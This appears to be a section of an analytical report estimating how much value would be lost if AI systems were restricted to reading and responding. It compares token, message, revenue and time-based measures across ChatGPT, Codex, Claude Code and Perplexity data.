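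Suppose a restriction halves the value of Codex use and leaves the value of ChatGPT use unchanged. Weighted by tokens, the share of value remaining would be 92% for individuals, 68% for organisations and 50% for OpenAI staff. The half is an assumption, but the results would also differ between the three groups with another figure, because Codex accounts for a different share of each group's tokens.

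### The average user and the total

Counting people and counting tokens also give different results within a single occupation. Among engineers with organisational accounts, the average engineer generated 26.8% of their output tokens in Codex, but Codex accounted for 88.3% of all the engineers' output tokens combined. Johnston and colleagues calculated the first figure by averaging each engineer's own share, which counts every engineer equally, and the second by adding up the tokens first, so an engineer who generates 40 times as much text counts 40 times as much.

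Codex can generate most of a team's tokens even when the average member's Codex share is well under half. In a hypothetical team of ten engineers, seven use only ChatGPT and generate 10,000 tokens each. The other three generate 400,000 each, 90% of them in Codex. The average Codex share per engineer is 3 × 90% ÷ 10, or 27%, but Codex generates 1,080,000 of the team's 1,270,000 tokens, or 85%.

Lawyers show the same pattern at a lower level, with Codex accounting for 1.9% of the average user's tokens and 17.6% of the group's. *How agents are transforming work* (OpenAI, 2026) reports the pattern even inside OpenAI, where Codex accounts for more than 85% of the average worker's tokens and 99.8% of all tokens.

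The average is better for estimating how many people would notice a restriction, while the total is better for estimating how much of the models' output it would affect. The total depends heavily on a few intensive users and firms. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that Codex accounted for 64% of output tokens among the company's enterprise customers worldwide in June 2026. This is close to the 63.3% above but is hardly independent confirmation, since both figures come from OpenAI's logs and include some of the same customers.

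In the same data, the top 10% of firms generated 8.3 times as many tokens per active user as firms near the middle, up from 2.6 times in January. If all firms had the same number of users, and every firm outside the top 10% behaved like the middle firms, the top 10% would generate about 48% of all tokens, compared with 22% in January. The token share therefore increasingly reflects how a small group of heavy users among companies uses AI.

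Counting messages has the opposite bias. A message thanking ChatGPT counts the same as one that starts an hour of agent work. Anthropic found that a typical prompt in Claude Code led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output, so counting messages understates how much the agent does after each one.

Messages show what people ask each kind of product for. In a sample of more than 10 million messages from enterprise customers, OpenAI found that writing was still the most common use of ChatGPT, while coding and "system or agent operations" made up nearly 75% of messages to agents. Even in recruiting, a nontechnical department, system or agent operations accounted for 32% of messages. That category probably includes many actions, but it isn't a count of them, because it could also include questions about how to configure a system.

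### What a token is worth

Tokens measure how much text a model generates, and some of that text is worth very little. An agent may read a file, write a fix, see it fail a test, read the file again and write another fix. Johnston and colleagues count only output tokens, so their figure includes both fixes but not the rereading. Counting input as well would make agents look even larger. A parent who asks whether two medicines are safe together may get a 100-token answer that matters more than an afternoon of failed debugging. For this reason, OpenAI calls tokens an imperfect measure of business value, though a useful proxy for how much work people hand over.

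The 99.8% for OpenAI's staff is the least convincing as a measure of value, because the company doesn't limit their use. They pay nothing for extra tokens, so they have little reason to avoid using them on low-value tasks. On 11 June the median employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours. Those at the 99th percentile had recently averaged about 71 hours of running time a day, which required running several agents at once. The median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, but it is very unlikely that the legal department got 13 times as much done.

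One way to see how much this matters is to let a Codex token be worth *v* times as much as a ChatGPT token. Codex's share of the value is then:

value share = *t* × *v* ÷ (*t* × *v* + 1 − *t*)

| Worth of a Codex token (ChatGPT token = 1) | Individuals | Organisations | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 78% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 16.5% | 63% | 99.8% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 46% | 99.6% |
| 0.1 | 2% | 15% | 98% |

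For organisations, most of the value comes from ChatGPT if a Codex token is worth less than about 0.58 of a ChatGPT token, and from Codex if it is worth more. Nobody has measured this ratio, *v*, but 0.1 isn't an absurd value. Codex users in organisations generate about ten times as many tokens in Codex as the average active user does in ChatGPT, so a *v* of 0.1 would mean that the two products are worth about the same to each person who uses them.

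The best evidence that more valuable work uses more tokens comes from the June report of Anthropic's Economic Index. The report matched work conversations in chat and Cowork to the occupation that typically does the task, then compared the tokens used with that occupation's median wage. Conversations matched to the best-paid third of occupations used 2.07 times as many tokens as those matched to the worst-paid third. For example, conversations about the tasks of marketing managers, who earn about $80 an hour, used about 2.5 times as many tokens as those about the tasks of editors, who earn about $37.

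The exceptions are large, however. Pharmacists earn $68 an hour and statistical assistants $24, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks used only about a twentieth as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' tasks. If a conversation's value were proportional to the hourly wage, each token about pharmacy would be worth nearly 60 times as much as one about statistical assistance. Counting by tokens would give these short medical answers almost no weight.

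Anthropic attributes about 44% of the link between wages and tokens to the kinds of output that different occupations need. Conversations that build an app use more than three times the median number of tokens, while a typical explanation uses about a fifth of the median. Counting tokens therefore gives an app at least 15 times the weight of an explanation. That weight is justified for some apps, but it mostly reflects their length. It also lowers the share of use that would survive a restriction on AI actions, because explanations survive any such restriction, while apps often need someone to install them.

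A wage is also an odd measure of a conversation's value. It is what employers pay the people who usually do such tasks, but the person asking about a pharmacist's task may well be a patient. And because the comparison covers only chat and Cowork, it can't show whether a token from a coding agent is worth more or less than one from a chat.

Anthropic made a more direct estimate for Claude Code by having a model judge what the work in each session would cost on a freelance marketplace. It calibrated the model's judgments against real job postings. The average estimated value of a session rose 27% between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic calls the prices coarse and uses them to compare tasks over time, not as dollar values.

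Freelance prices are clearly a better measure than tokens because failed attempts use more tokens but don't make a job more valuable. But the prices reflect the task the user attempted, whether or not it worked. In sessions by users with at least intermediate expertise in the task, Claude at least partly succeeded over 90% of the time, but it reached "verified success", which requires hard evidence such as passing tests, only 28% to 33% of the time. Anthropic also couldn't see whether anyone later used the code. The study priced only Claude Code sessions, so it doesn't help decide how much weight to give chat.

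### One job, many API calls

One task can also appear as several requests in API records, because an agent's software sends the model a new request after each tool result. If the manager of the online shop asks Claude Code to repair the checkout page, the software sends separate requests for reading the file, editing it and testing the repair.

The manager's one job for Claude might appear as six or seven records in a sample of API calls. A classifier that sees each record alone might label one as analysing software, another as writing code and a third as testing it. Anthropic explains in its March report that Claude Code's calls appear in the API data as distinct tasks in this way. As a result, the ten most common tasks made up about the same share of API traffic in February 2026 as three months before, although coding had grown considerably.

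Real jobs are longer than this one. A typical Claude Code session has about four turns, and each sets off about ten actions, so one session could produce around 40 calls. If a share *s* of all jobs goes to agents that make *k* calls each, and every other job takes one call, then:

agents' share of API records = *s* × *k* ÷ (*s* × *k* + 1 − *s*)

Agents that handle 5% of jobs and make 40 calls per job account for 68% of the records. Coding's share of API traffic may therefore rise because more people use coding agents, or only because each job takes more steps.

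The splitting also makes a file edit look like an output, because the model writes the edit in a call and the software changes the file afterwards. Counting whole sessions avoids both problems, which makes the Claude Code study easier to interpret than the API figures. But the study leaves out non-interactive use, in which software starts the agent and nobody steers it. Anthropic describes this as a substantial share of activity, and it is probably where the agent is most likely to act without asking.

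### What revenue measures

Money has one advantage over the other counts, since somebody had to decide that the use was worth paying for. Anthropic's figures are the most detailed because it has filed to go public. According to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), customers who pay by use provided about $3.8 billion of Anthropic's nearly $4.6 billion in revenue in 2025, and subscriptions provided $789 million. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by an investment-research firm, gives a similar split for the first nine months of 2026, with $26.3 billion (79%) from use and $6.9 billion (21%) from subscriptions.

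About four-fifths of revenue comes from sources other than subscriptions, but the split between subscriptions and other revenue doesn't match the split between chat and agents. Subscribers can use Claude Code within their plans, and many API customers buy translations, summaries or drafts that involve no action by Claude.

PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) puts Claude Code's annual recurring revenue at $2.5 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $4.7 billion, or about $19 billion a year, so Claude Code would have been about 13% of it. This estimate is very rough, because the two figures may refer to different months and the company's revenue more than doubled in the following quarter. It also leaves out other companies' coding agents that run on Claude, because what those companies pay Anthropic appears as ordinary API revenue. The share of Anthropic's revenue that comes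 from all coding agents must therefore be higher than 13% if the Claude Code estimate is right, but these figures don't show by how much.

Even OpenAI's total revenue has been uncertain. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put its annualized revenue at $50 billion, about $20 billion less than earlier reports. Reuters reports that Anthropic lists the fees it pays to cloud partners as an expense, so its revenue includes the partners' cut. If it were compared with a company that counts only what it keeps, part of the difference in revenue would come from accounting methods.

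Counting revenue also gives a small number of large buyers most of the weight. According to Sacra, about 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 over a year provided 74% of Anthropic's revenue, and about 40 million smaller customers provided the other 26%. The large customers averaged about $2.2 million each and the smaller ones about $230, so a large customer counts nearly 10,000 times as much. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that five customers accounted for roughly 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If one of them moved its coding agents to another company's model, the revenue-weighted share of agent use at Anthropic could fall noticeably even if no other customer changed how it used AI.

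Prices change for reasons unrelated to usefulness. Anthropic estimated that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, though the customers who paid less were presumably no worse off. The same job can also cost different amounts at different companies. In *Is revenue the wrong way to value AI?*, Albergotti (2026) describes quickly using up the allowance on a $20 Claude subscription while building something with Claude Code, but getting much further with Codex on an OpenAI subscription. Albergotti would rather know how many tokens each company generates and what share of them customers pay for, but neither number is public.

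Supply also affects revenue. ITPro's *OpenAI CFO teases new money-making plans* quotes Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, as saying that revenue "directly tracks available compute" and that more computing capacity would have brought in more customers. If so, revenue in those years partly measured how much OpenAI could supply.

Revenue gives a minimum for what AI help is worth to customers. Someone who pays $20 a month presumably expects at least $20 worth of help, but may be getting $30 worth or $3,000. For people who pay nothing the minimum is zero, so a revenue-weighted share leaves out free uses such as the student's explanation and the parent's question about medicines. Most free use is probably chat, since few individuals use Codex, so weighting by revenue will tend to exaggerate how much value would be lost if actions were restricted. Adverts, which OpenAI announced in January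 2026 for some ChatGPT users, bring in some revenue from free use, but the amount depends on what a user's attention is worth to an advertiser.

### What the sources cover

The main sources differ in date and product as well as unit, so even two figures in the same unit may not be comparable.

| Source | Unit | Dates | Products covered | Products missing | Chinese or self-hosted models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
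| Chatterji and colleagues (ChatGPT paper) | Message | May 2024 – June 2025 | ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Business accounts, API, Codex | No |
| OpenAI Signals | Message | July 2024 – Sept 2026 | ChatGPT Free, Go, Plus and Pro | Enterprise accounts, API, Codex | No |
| Tomlinson and colleagues | Conversation | Jan – Sept 2024 | Bing Copilot in the US | Workplace and coding versions of Copilot | No |
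| Counts and colleagues | Conversation | Feb 2026 | M365 Copilot Chat | Copilot used directly on documents and emails | No |
| Anthropic, March index | Conversation or API call | 5–12 Feb 2026 | Claude.ai, Anthropic's own API | Claude bought through other companies' clouds | No |
| Anthropic, June index | Conversation | Spring 2026 | Chat and Cowork | Claude Code and API, in the headline results | No |
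| Anthropic, Claude Code study | Session | Oct 2025 – Apr 2026 | Interactive Claude Code | Non-interactive runs | No |
| Anthropic, study of agent autonomy | Tool call | Late 2025 – early 2026 | Anthropic's own API | Claude bought through other companies' clouds | No |
| Johnston and colleagues | User or output token | 28 days to 11 June 2026 | ChatGPT and Codex | API | No |
| OpenAI, enterprise data | Output token or message | June 2026 for tokens | Enterprise ChatGPT and Codex | Individual accounts; API, in the token share | No |
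| *State of AI* | Token | To late 2025 | Models sold through OpenRouter | Chatbots, direct API sales | Chinese models only |
| Stein | Tool download | Nov 2024 – Feb 2026 | Public tools for agents | Connectors that chatbot companies host | Possibly, but not separated |
| Sacra | Dollar | Jan – Sept 2026 | All paid Claude products | Free use | No |

The index samples only API traffic that comes to Anthropic directly, so it misses traffic through Amazon's and Google's clouds. Reuters reports that 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025 went through those clouds. Large firms often buy software through a cloud provider they already use, and their agents may do different work from those of a start-up that signs up with Anthropic directly. None of the sources covers Google's Gemini app either, although it has more than a billion monthly users.

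Chinese models leave a different gap in the data because many are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. When people run one on their own computers, the company that made it has no record of that use. Some Western products also build on these models. Sacra notes that Composer 2.5, a model from the coding tool Cursor, is based on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Programmers' use of Composer 2.5 doesn't appear in OpenAI's or Anthropic's data. Moonshot's newer models are also built for agents, so the missing use could include many actions, but there is no basis for estimating how many.

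Most of the figures come from companies that sell the products. The Codex study has six authors, all of whom list OpenAI as an affiliation, two of them as paid contractors, and other OpenAI staff reviewed the paper. A company that sells agents has an interest in showing that agents are taking over, and the shift appears largest when output tokens are counted. But the paper also reports that fewer than 1% of individual users had used Codex, a figure that does little to promote the product. It prints the instructions its classifiers followed, so outsiders can criticise them, but they can't rerun them on private messages.

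Outside evidence exists mainly for programming. Baumann and colleagues collected sessions from developers who had agreed to share them, and Richards and colleagues used agents' logs from public GitHub projects, so other researchers can check what the agents did. Stein's counts come from public registries. OpenRouter doesn't develop the leading models, but it sells access to them. For chat, the closest to an independent check is a pilot in which Anthropic let three outside research groups design their own studies of Claude use. The groups chose their questions but depended on Anthropic for the records, which they could study only as aggregate data through the company's analysis tool.

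## How much value is lost when people must carry out the steps themselves

When an AI system may not act, a person can still copy its code into a file, send its draft or make the payment it worked out. The restriction costs that person extra time, and makes some tasks no longer worth starting. Measuring everything in minutes gives the retention of a single task:

retention = (value − minutes by hand) ÷ (value − minutes with the agent)

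A task's value is the most time the user would give up to have it finished. The minutes by hand are the time the user spends carrying out the system's suggestions, and the minutes with the agent are the time the user spends instructing the agent and reviewing its work. If the minutes by hand exceed the value, the user drops the task and retention is zero.

Suppose a repair to the online shop's checkout page is worth 60 minutes of the manager's time. If an agent edits and tests the page, the manager spends 5 minutes reviewing the work and gains 55. With a chatbot, the manager has to paste in each suggested change, try the page and report what happened, which takes about 2 minutes a round. Twelve rounds take 24 minutes and leave a gain of 36, so retention is 36 ÷ 55, or about 65%. Sixty rounds would take two hours, which is more than the repair is worth, so the manager wouldn't attempt it.

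| Rounds by hand | Retention if the fix is worth 60 minutes | Retention if it is worth 600 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98% | almost 100% |
| 12 | 65% | 97% |
| 24 | 22% | 93% |
| 60 | 0% | 81% |

Fixing a fault that stops every order may be worth ten hours, which makes even sixty tedious rounds worthwhile. Small jobs with many steps lose the largest fraction of their value, although the ten-hour job loses more time (115 minutes, compared with 55).

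The formula treats each task separately, so it understates the loss for anyone with more work than time. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four tasks, worth 20, 50, 70 and 200 units. They take 18, 35, 52 and 171 units of time by chat, and 18, 20, 21 and 28 when an agent is also available. With unlimited time, the chat user would gain a net 64 units and the agent user 253, so retention would be 25%. But if each has only 87 units of time, the agent user can still do all four tasks, while the chat user does best with the middle two and gains 33. Retention is then 13%. The numbers are invented, but time spent pasting does leave less time for other tasks.

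### Matched tasks on Perplexity

Yang and colleagues also have the closest data for this comparison. The AI company Perplexity offers Search, which looks things up and answers, and Computer, an agent it released in February 2026. The researchers took 10,000 pairs of sessions from the three months after the release, in which the same person typed a nearly identical first request into both products. They kept a pair only if Computer used at least one "do" tool, for example to run a command, write a file or click through a web application. This matching holds the user and the task almost constant, which none of the comparisons between ChatGPT and Codex did.

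They estimate that the average task took 269 minutes when a person used Search and did the rest themselves, and 36 minutes with Computer, or 87% less. The 36 minutes consist of 26 minutes of Computer running and an assumed 10 minutes for the user to write the request and check the result.

Yang and colleagues estimated the 269 minutes by counting Computer's "do" calls and assigning a fixed human time to each: 15 minutes to write a file, 10 to edit one, 5 to run a terminal command and half a minute for a click. As a check, they had a language model estimate the human time from the request alone, and its average was 227 minutes. They also interviewed 25 Computer users, and those who could give figures recalled speedups ranging from 5 times to more than 300 times. All three methods point to a large saving, but they rely on assumed times, a model's guess and people's memories.

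The researchers couldn't observe what a task was worth to the user, so retention has to be calculated from assumed values. This calculation treats every task as average and counts only the 10 minutes of the user's own time with Computer, since the user can do something else while it runs. A task worth ten hours then retains (600 − 269) ÷ (600 − 10), or 56%. A task worth five hours retains 11%, and anything worth less than about four and a half hours retains nothing.

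Those figures are much too low for a read-and-respond restriction, because the person in this calculation writes every file from scratch. A system that may only respond can return the full text of a file, which the person might save in one minute instead of spending 15 writing it. If every step shrank in the same proportion, the 269 minutes would become 18. The five-hour task would retain 97% of its value, and a one-hour task would retain 84%.

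Clicks and payments wouldn't shrink in the same way, so the true figures are lower. But a sealed workspace would let the system run many of the commands itself, which removes other steps altogether. In the study's sensitivity analysis, Computer no longer finishes sooner on average if the assumed times are more than about seven times too high.

Only 7.9% of the matched Computer sessions called an outside app through a connector, although others may have changed something through the browser. In a separate sample of 100,000 Computer requests, the most common tasks were research and analysis (25.8%), followed by creating documents and other assets (18.6%). Much of what people ask Computer to do therefore results in something it could give back to them, such as an analysis or a document.

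The matching biases the sample in both directions. Some people presumably typed their request into Computer because Search hadn't given them what they needed, which would overrepresent tasks for which a response isn't enough. But the sample also excludes tasks that nobody would bring to a search product.

Yang and colleagues compared 5,000 Computer requests with 5,000 Search requests from the same users and found that 23% of the Computer requests involved at least one occupational task that never appeared in the Search requests. Their list has 18,796 tasks, so some must be missing from 5,000 requests by chance. The tasks found only in Computer were mostly building software and websites, writing manuals and drawing charts, so people wanted more than an explanation, but much of what they wanted was an output.

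### Rounds of conversation

The blog posts in Anthropic's June report look like the checkout example, since a typical one took 13 rounds in chat and Cowork but a single prompt in Claude Code. Suppose a post is worth an hour, each round takes 2 minutes, and reviewing the post in Claude Code takes 5 minutes. The net value would be 34 minutes in chat and Cowork and 55 minutes in Claude Code, so chat and Cowork would retain 62% of the value.

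That would misuse the finding, because writing a blog post requires no action in either product. Claude could return the whole post as text from one prompt, and the user would then paste it into a website. Cowork can also edit files, so the group with 13 rounds did have actions available. The gap shows that people work differently in the two products, perhaps because writers who care about the wording prefer a chat.

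Some rounds also add value, because users can catch mistakes. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that in November 2025, Claude's success rate on the API fell to 50% for tasks that would take a person about 3.5 hours. In chat, Anthropic estimated that it would fall to 50% at about 19 hours, and attributed the difference to users being able to correct Claude as it worked. The exact gap means little now, because newer models manage much longer tasks unaided and people bring different work to the two products. But a manager who tests each change to the checkout may notice on the fourth round that discount codes have stopped working, so some of the 24 minutes may not be wasted.

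Agents don't necessarily end the back-and-forth either. In the matched Perplexity sessions, users sent an average of 5.3 messages to Computer and 2.8 to Search. Requests that moved the task forward made up about 53% of follow-ups in both. Users asked Computer slightly more often than Search to add to what it had made, and slightly less often to explain it.

### Experiments that remove some of the actions

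A clean experiment would give everyone the same model and let it act for only half of them. *EverydayBench* (2026), a set of realistic digital tasks, includes a small, similar test without people. It ran Codex with the same model on 25 tasks, once with web search only and once with the ability to operate web pages. With computer use, the agent sorted and filtered listings, changed site preferences and typed details into a travel-insurance site to get quotes. It passed 32% of the tasks either way. Its average score on the detailed marking scheme was 78.4 with computer use and 77.4 without, so it kept about 99% of the quality by that measure.

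Thirty-two per cent of 25 tasks is eight, and with so few tasks the experiment could easily miss a real difference of 10 or 20 points. The experiment also removed only the handling of web pages, and the score depends on the finished work the agent delivers. The result therefore applies to tasks in which the agent clicks to find information. An agent with only search would have failed if the task had been to buy the insurance.

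For programmers, most of the evidence compares different ways of working. Johnston and colleagues summarise Sarkar (2026), who used data from an AI-assisted programming platform and found that agents shift work from typing code towards delegating it. This is good evidence that people hand over the steps once they can, but it doesn't measure the value of those steps, because a chatbot that returns a finished function also saves the typing. Yang and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which AI tools made developers 19% slower. The trial is a reason not to trust people's own estimates of time saved, but it compared tools from early 2025 with no AI at all, so it can't be used to estimate how much of the value of today's agents would remain if people carried out the steps themselves.

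Research on how work is organised helps identify where a restriction would reduce the value of AI. Johnston and colleagues report that Demirer and co-authors (2026) found that productivity gains are largest when AI can carry out an unbroken chain of activities. A person who has to take over in the middle must read what has happened so far, do the step and explain the result before the AI can continue.

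Two jobs with the same number of actions can lose different amounts of time to handovers, a difference that a count of actions would miss. For example, two jobs might each have ten steps, four of which are actions. In the first, the AI reads an order, checks the policy, works out a refund and drafts the letter before any of the four actions is needed, so the manager can do them all in one sitting. The second is the checkout repair, where each change has to go live before the AI can choose the next one, so the manager has to take over four times. If each handover adds 5 minutes to the time the actions themselves take, the first job takes 5 minutes longer and the second takes 20 minutes longer.

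Demirer and co-authors point out in a second 2026 paper that large gains on single tasks may add much less to final output, because people later in the process remain a bottleneck. Restricting AI from carrying out steps therefore loses less value. If a lawyer takes a week to approve each contract, it hardly matters whether the AI or an assistant files the draft.

### What users' choices prove

Chat logs can't be used to measure demand for actions that the product never offered, so people who think actions are valuable often cite what happened once agents arrived. They argue that people who already had a good chatbot moved their work to an agent when offered one, and that since these people know their own work, the agent's ability to act must be worth a lot to them.

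The movement is real. Johnston and colleagues report that weekly users of Codex increased more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026. Yang and colleagues report that total Computer queries by late May had reached 84 times the first week's number. (That sounds larger than it is, because it is a running total. A product with perfectly flat use would have reached about 13 times after 90 days.)

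The movement to Codex is stronger evidence of its value when people pay to use it. OpenAI's staff, with their 99.8% token share, pay nothing for extra use, so their preference for Codex is weak evidence. Subscribers outside the company had to decide that a plan was worth buying, but Codex was also open to people on free plans.

Johnston and colleagues' chart of Codex's growth marks the launches of the Mac and Windows apps and the opening of access to free users, any of which could also raise the number of users without making actions more useful. The research also comes from interested parties. PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents* notes that three of the paper's four authors work for Perplexity and that the paper includes no competing product. This is a stronger reason to scrutinize the assumed 15 minutes per file than to doubt that customers keep coming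 back.

I would not expect either point to worry someone who has watched a colleague take up a coding agent.

The bundling of better models with agents is harder to discount. Computer spent $4 to $10 on models for each task and Search about 5 cents, so users who preferred Computer were also choosing a system that spent 80 to 200 times as much on models. Users showed clear dissatisfaction after 1.3% of Computer's replies and 2.9% of Search's, but longer reading and reasoning could explain that difference, and a system restricted to giving answers could also run for 26 minutes.

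Convenience is the objection that matters most for retention. If the checkout repair takes 5 minutes with an agent and 6 by hand, a sensible manager will choose the agent every time, yet working by hand still keeps 54 of the 55 minutes saved, so retention is 98%. The manager's choice shows which option is better, but not by how much. Even if everyone switched to agents, requiring people to carry out the steps themselves might lose almost none of the value or nearly all of it.

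Yang and colleagues matched about 62,000 people who took up Computer with a similar number who didn't, and found that taking it up added roughly one Search query a day. If people had wanted actions rather than answers all along, we would expect them to ask fewer questions once they had Computer.

Restricting agents also loses value from tasks that people start only because an agent is available. In a staff survey in August 2025, Anthropic found that 27% of the work its employees did with Claude would not otherwise have been done. People would drop some of those tasks under a restriction, but many were probably worth little. For example, if a task is worth 15 minutes and takes 5 with an agent but 24 by hand, the user won't do it by hand. Its retention is zero, but the user loses only 10 minutes.

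### The work of checking

Agents save less time than their speed suggests, because a person still has to check what they did. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of the company's own workforce, provides the best evidence. By August 2026, the agents employees directed worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents wrote would take half the working week.

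Hochstein (2026), who writes about software failures, explains in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that that figure is calculated from the average number of tokens in a session, so it describes what full reading would take, not what anyone does. Hochstein also points out that the paper never discusses whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. If much of the unread text is worthless, losing it would matter little.

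Other findings from the study also suggest that people slow the work down. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*, Claude spends about 80% of interactive session time waiting for a person. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. On Perplexity, 38% of the matched Computer sessions paused at least once for the user, most often for an approval.

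Even when people have to read the AI's work anyway, a restriction can lose much of the value. The loss depends on whether they would catch the same mistakes while carrying out the steps. Suppose a careful check of the checkout repair takes 20 minutes instead of 5. If the manager would notice the same mistakes while pasting and testing, the work by hand still takes 24 minutes, and retention rises from 65% to (60 − 24) ÷ (60 − 20), or 90%. But if the manager needs the extra 15 minutes of checking either way, the work by hand takes 39 minutes and retention falls to 21 ÷ 40, or about 53%, because the pasting adds as much time as before while the AI saves less time overall.

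The need to catch mistakes is therefore a reason to have people carry out a step themselves if doing it reveals those mistakes, as testing a web page often does. But pasting a forty-page contract into an email doesn't reveal an error in one of its clauses.

A restriction would also limit how much work gets done. An employee with ten hours a week for material that takes twenty hours to read would have to skim it or use the agents less. At present, the agents can keep working while the employee reads only what looks important. People who think unread work is dangerous will see the slower pace as a benefit, but it still reduces output.

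Anthropic's figures for output per worker give a rough idea of where the most value would be lost. TechRadar reports that between the end of 2025 and mid-2026, code commits per engineer rose to 5.1 times their earlier level, contracts per legal worker to 3.1 times and deals per salesperson to 1.7 times. A commit is only a saved batch of code changes, and the models improved over the same months, so these increases can't be attributed to actions alone. Still, their order is consistent with Demirer's work on chains, since an agent can write, test and commit code without stopping, while a deal still depends on a call between two people.

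### Which tasks keep their value

The number of steps left for the person, and whether the person has to be there for each one, are better guides to how much value is retained than subject matter is. In the Perplexity study, for example, programming had the largest time saving of any named subject (92%) when the researchers counted tool calls, but one of the smallest (81%) when a language model estimated the times.

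The table applies the formula to some typical jobs. Each is worth 60 minutes and needs 5 minutes of review, except the refunds, which are worth 370 minutes and need 10 minutes of review. All the times are assumptions.

| Task | What is left for the person | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a contract clause | Nothing | 100% |
| Write a letter or report | Check it and send it (6 minutes) | 98% |
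| Repair a program that the AI can test in a sealed workspace | Check and install the finished version (9 minutes) | 93% |
| Choose and buy a printer | Check the choice and place one order (10 minutes) | 91% |
| Repair a live checkout page | Twelve rounds of pasting and testing (24 minutes) | 65% |
| Issue 150 refunds from a prepared list | 150 payments (300 minutes) | 19% |
| Reply to customers within a minute, all night | Stay awake | About 0% |

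The third row depends on how strict the rule is. Under a text-only rule, the AI couldn't test its own repair, and the job would be more like the live checkout page case.

Many everyday tasks people give agents seem to belong in the upper half. According to Johnston and colleagues' summary of a 2025 study by Yang and others, early users of Comet, Perplexity's web-browsing agent, gave it tasks in productivity, learning, shopping, media, careers and travel. Stein adds that people used it mostly in knowledge-intensive occupations. Help with a course may require no action, and a shopper with a good recommendation needs only a few clicks to buy the product. Travel tasks vary more. Booking one hotel takes minutes, but rebooking a family's flights, trains and hotels after a cancellation could take most of a day, with prices changing between steps.

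The people Yang and colleagues interviewed described jobs nearer the bottom of the table. Some had Computer assemble regular reports from cloud documents and post them for review, or keep customer records up to date. Others used it for email backlogs and for collecting unpaid invoices. These users valued the agent because it kept up with work they had been neglecting. A chatbot could draft the emails, but users would still have to send them, which they could easily neglect too.

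## Estimates of how the share will change

People are giving AI longer tasks, and agents that can act are doing more of them, so restricting AI to reading and responding would probably sacrifice more value in 2027 than in 2026. One can estimate how much more by extending recent growth, by assuming that other people will come to use AI as the heaviest users do now, or by starting from what AI could do in each occupation. Each method depends on an assumption that could easily be wrong.

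### Extending recent growth

Weekly users of Codex increased more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) put the total at over 5 million on 2 June. By 30 September, more than 35 million people a week used either Codex or ChatGPT Work, a newer agent for general office tasks, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026).

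A fivefold rise in five months means doubling about every 65 days. From June to September, with the new product included, the doubling time was about 43 days. About 3% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users were using an agent in September 2026. At either rate, all of them would be by the end of August 2027, but growth will almost certainly slow before then.

Some of the growth also came from a single launch. 鲍 reports in *OpenAI智能体用户突破1000万，ChatGPT Work发布后需求翻倍* that the number of agent users nearly doubled within a few weeks in July, mainly because of ChatGPT Work. Extending the trend therefore assumes that OpenAI will keep making launches of that size. It may have made another in December, when it opened its always-on agents, called dots, to subscribers on the $20 plan (Mediasat, *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents*, 2026).

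Growth from a small base is even less useful for projection. OpenAI reports that weekly Codex users in enterprise legal teams grew 108-fold from February, compared with 5-fold among engineers. If the number of legal staff with accounts stayed the same, fewer than 1% of them must have used Codex in February, because a 108-fold increase from 1% would exceed 100%. In June the average legal user still generated only 1.9% of their tokens in Codex.

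Individual users are also giving Codex longer jobs. Johnston and colleagues had a model estimate how long each job would take an experienced person. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of users who set at least one eight-hour job in a month rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. For one-hour jobs, the share rose from 35.4% to 70.2%. The estimates come from a 0.1% sample of individual users who let OpenAI train on their data.

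Some of this could be because people used Codex more often, but the jobs also got longer. If 1% of requests are eight-hour jobs, someone who makes two requests a month has a 2% chance of setting at least one, while someone who makes 30 has a 26% chance. Heavier use can't explain both increases, though. If the mix of requests had stayed the same and each request were independent of the others, users would have had to make 2.8 times as many requests to produce the one-hour figures and 14 times as many to produce the eight-hour figures. This suggests eight-hour jobs became perhaps five times as common among requests.

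However, a long job may not need actions. In June, knowledge workers outside software made up about 20% of Codex users, and their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers. OpenAI found that they mainly used Codex to create reports, spreadsheets, presentations, contracts and similar products, which are outputs rather than actions. As agents spread from programmers to other office workers, the fraction of agent use that needs actions could fall even while total agent use rises.

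### OpenAI's staff as a preview

In January 2026, OpenAI's legal and recruiting staff hardly used Codex, although its engineers already used it for more than half of their AI work. By early April, Codex generated about 20% of output tokens in the late-adopting departments, and within a month it generated about 75%. If other companies follow the same path, their non-technical staff could switch to agents suddenly.

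Johnston and colleagues think usage at outside organisations in June 2026 looked much like usage inside OpenAI in the second half of 2025, which puts those organisations about 6 to 11 months behind. On that schedule, legal and recruiting teams elsewhere would make the same jump between about October 2026 and April 2027.

This projection assumes that other firms differ from OpenAI only in timing. That is doubtful because OpenAI puts no limit on its employees' use and was running training sessions to encourage it when the jump happened. Johnston and colleagues also point out that use differs across places where the same model is available, so adoption must depend on more than what the model can do.

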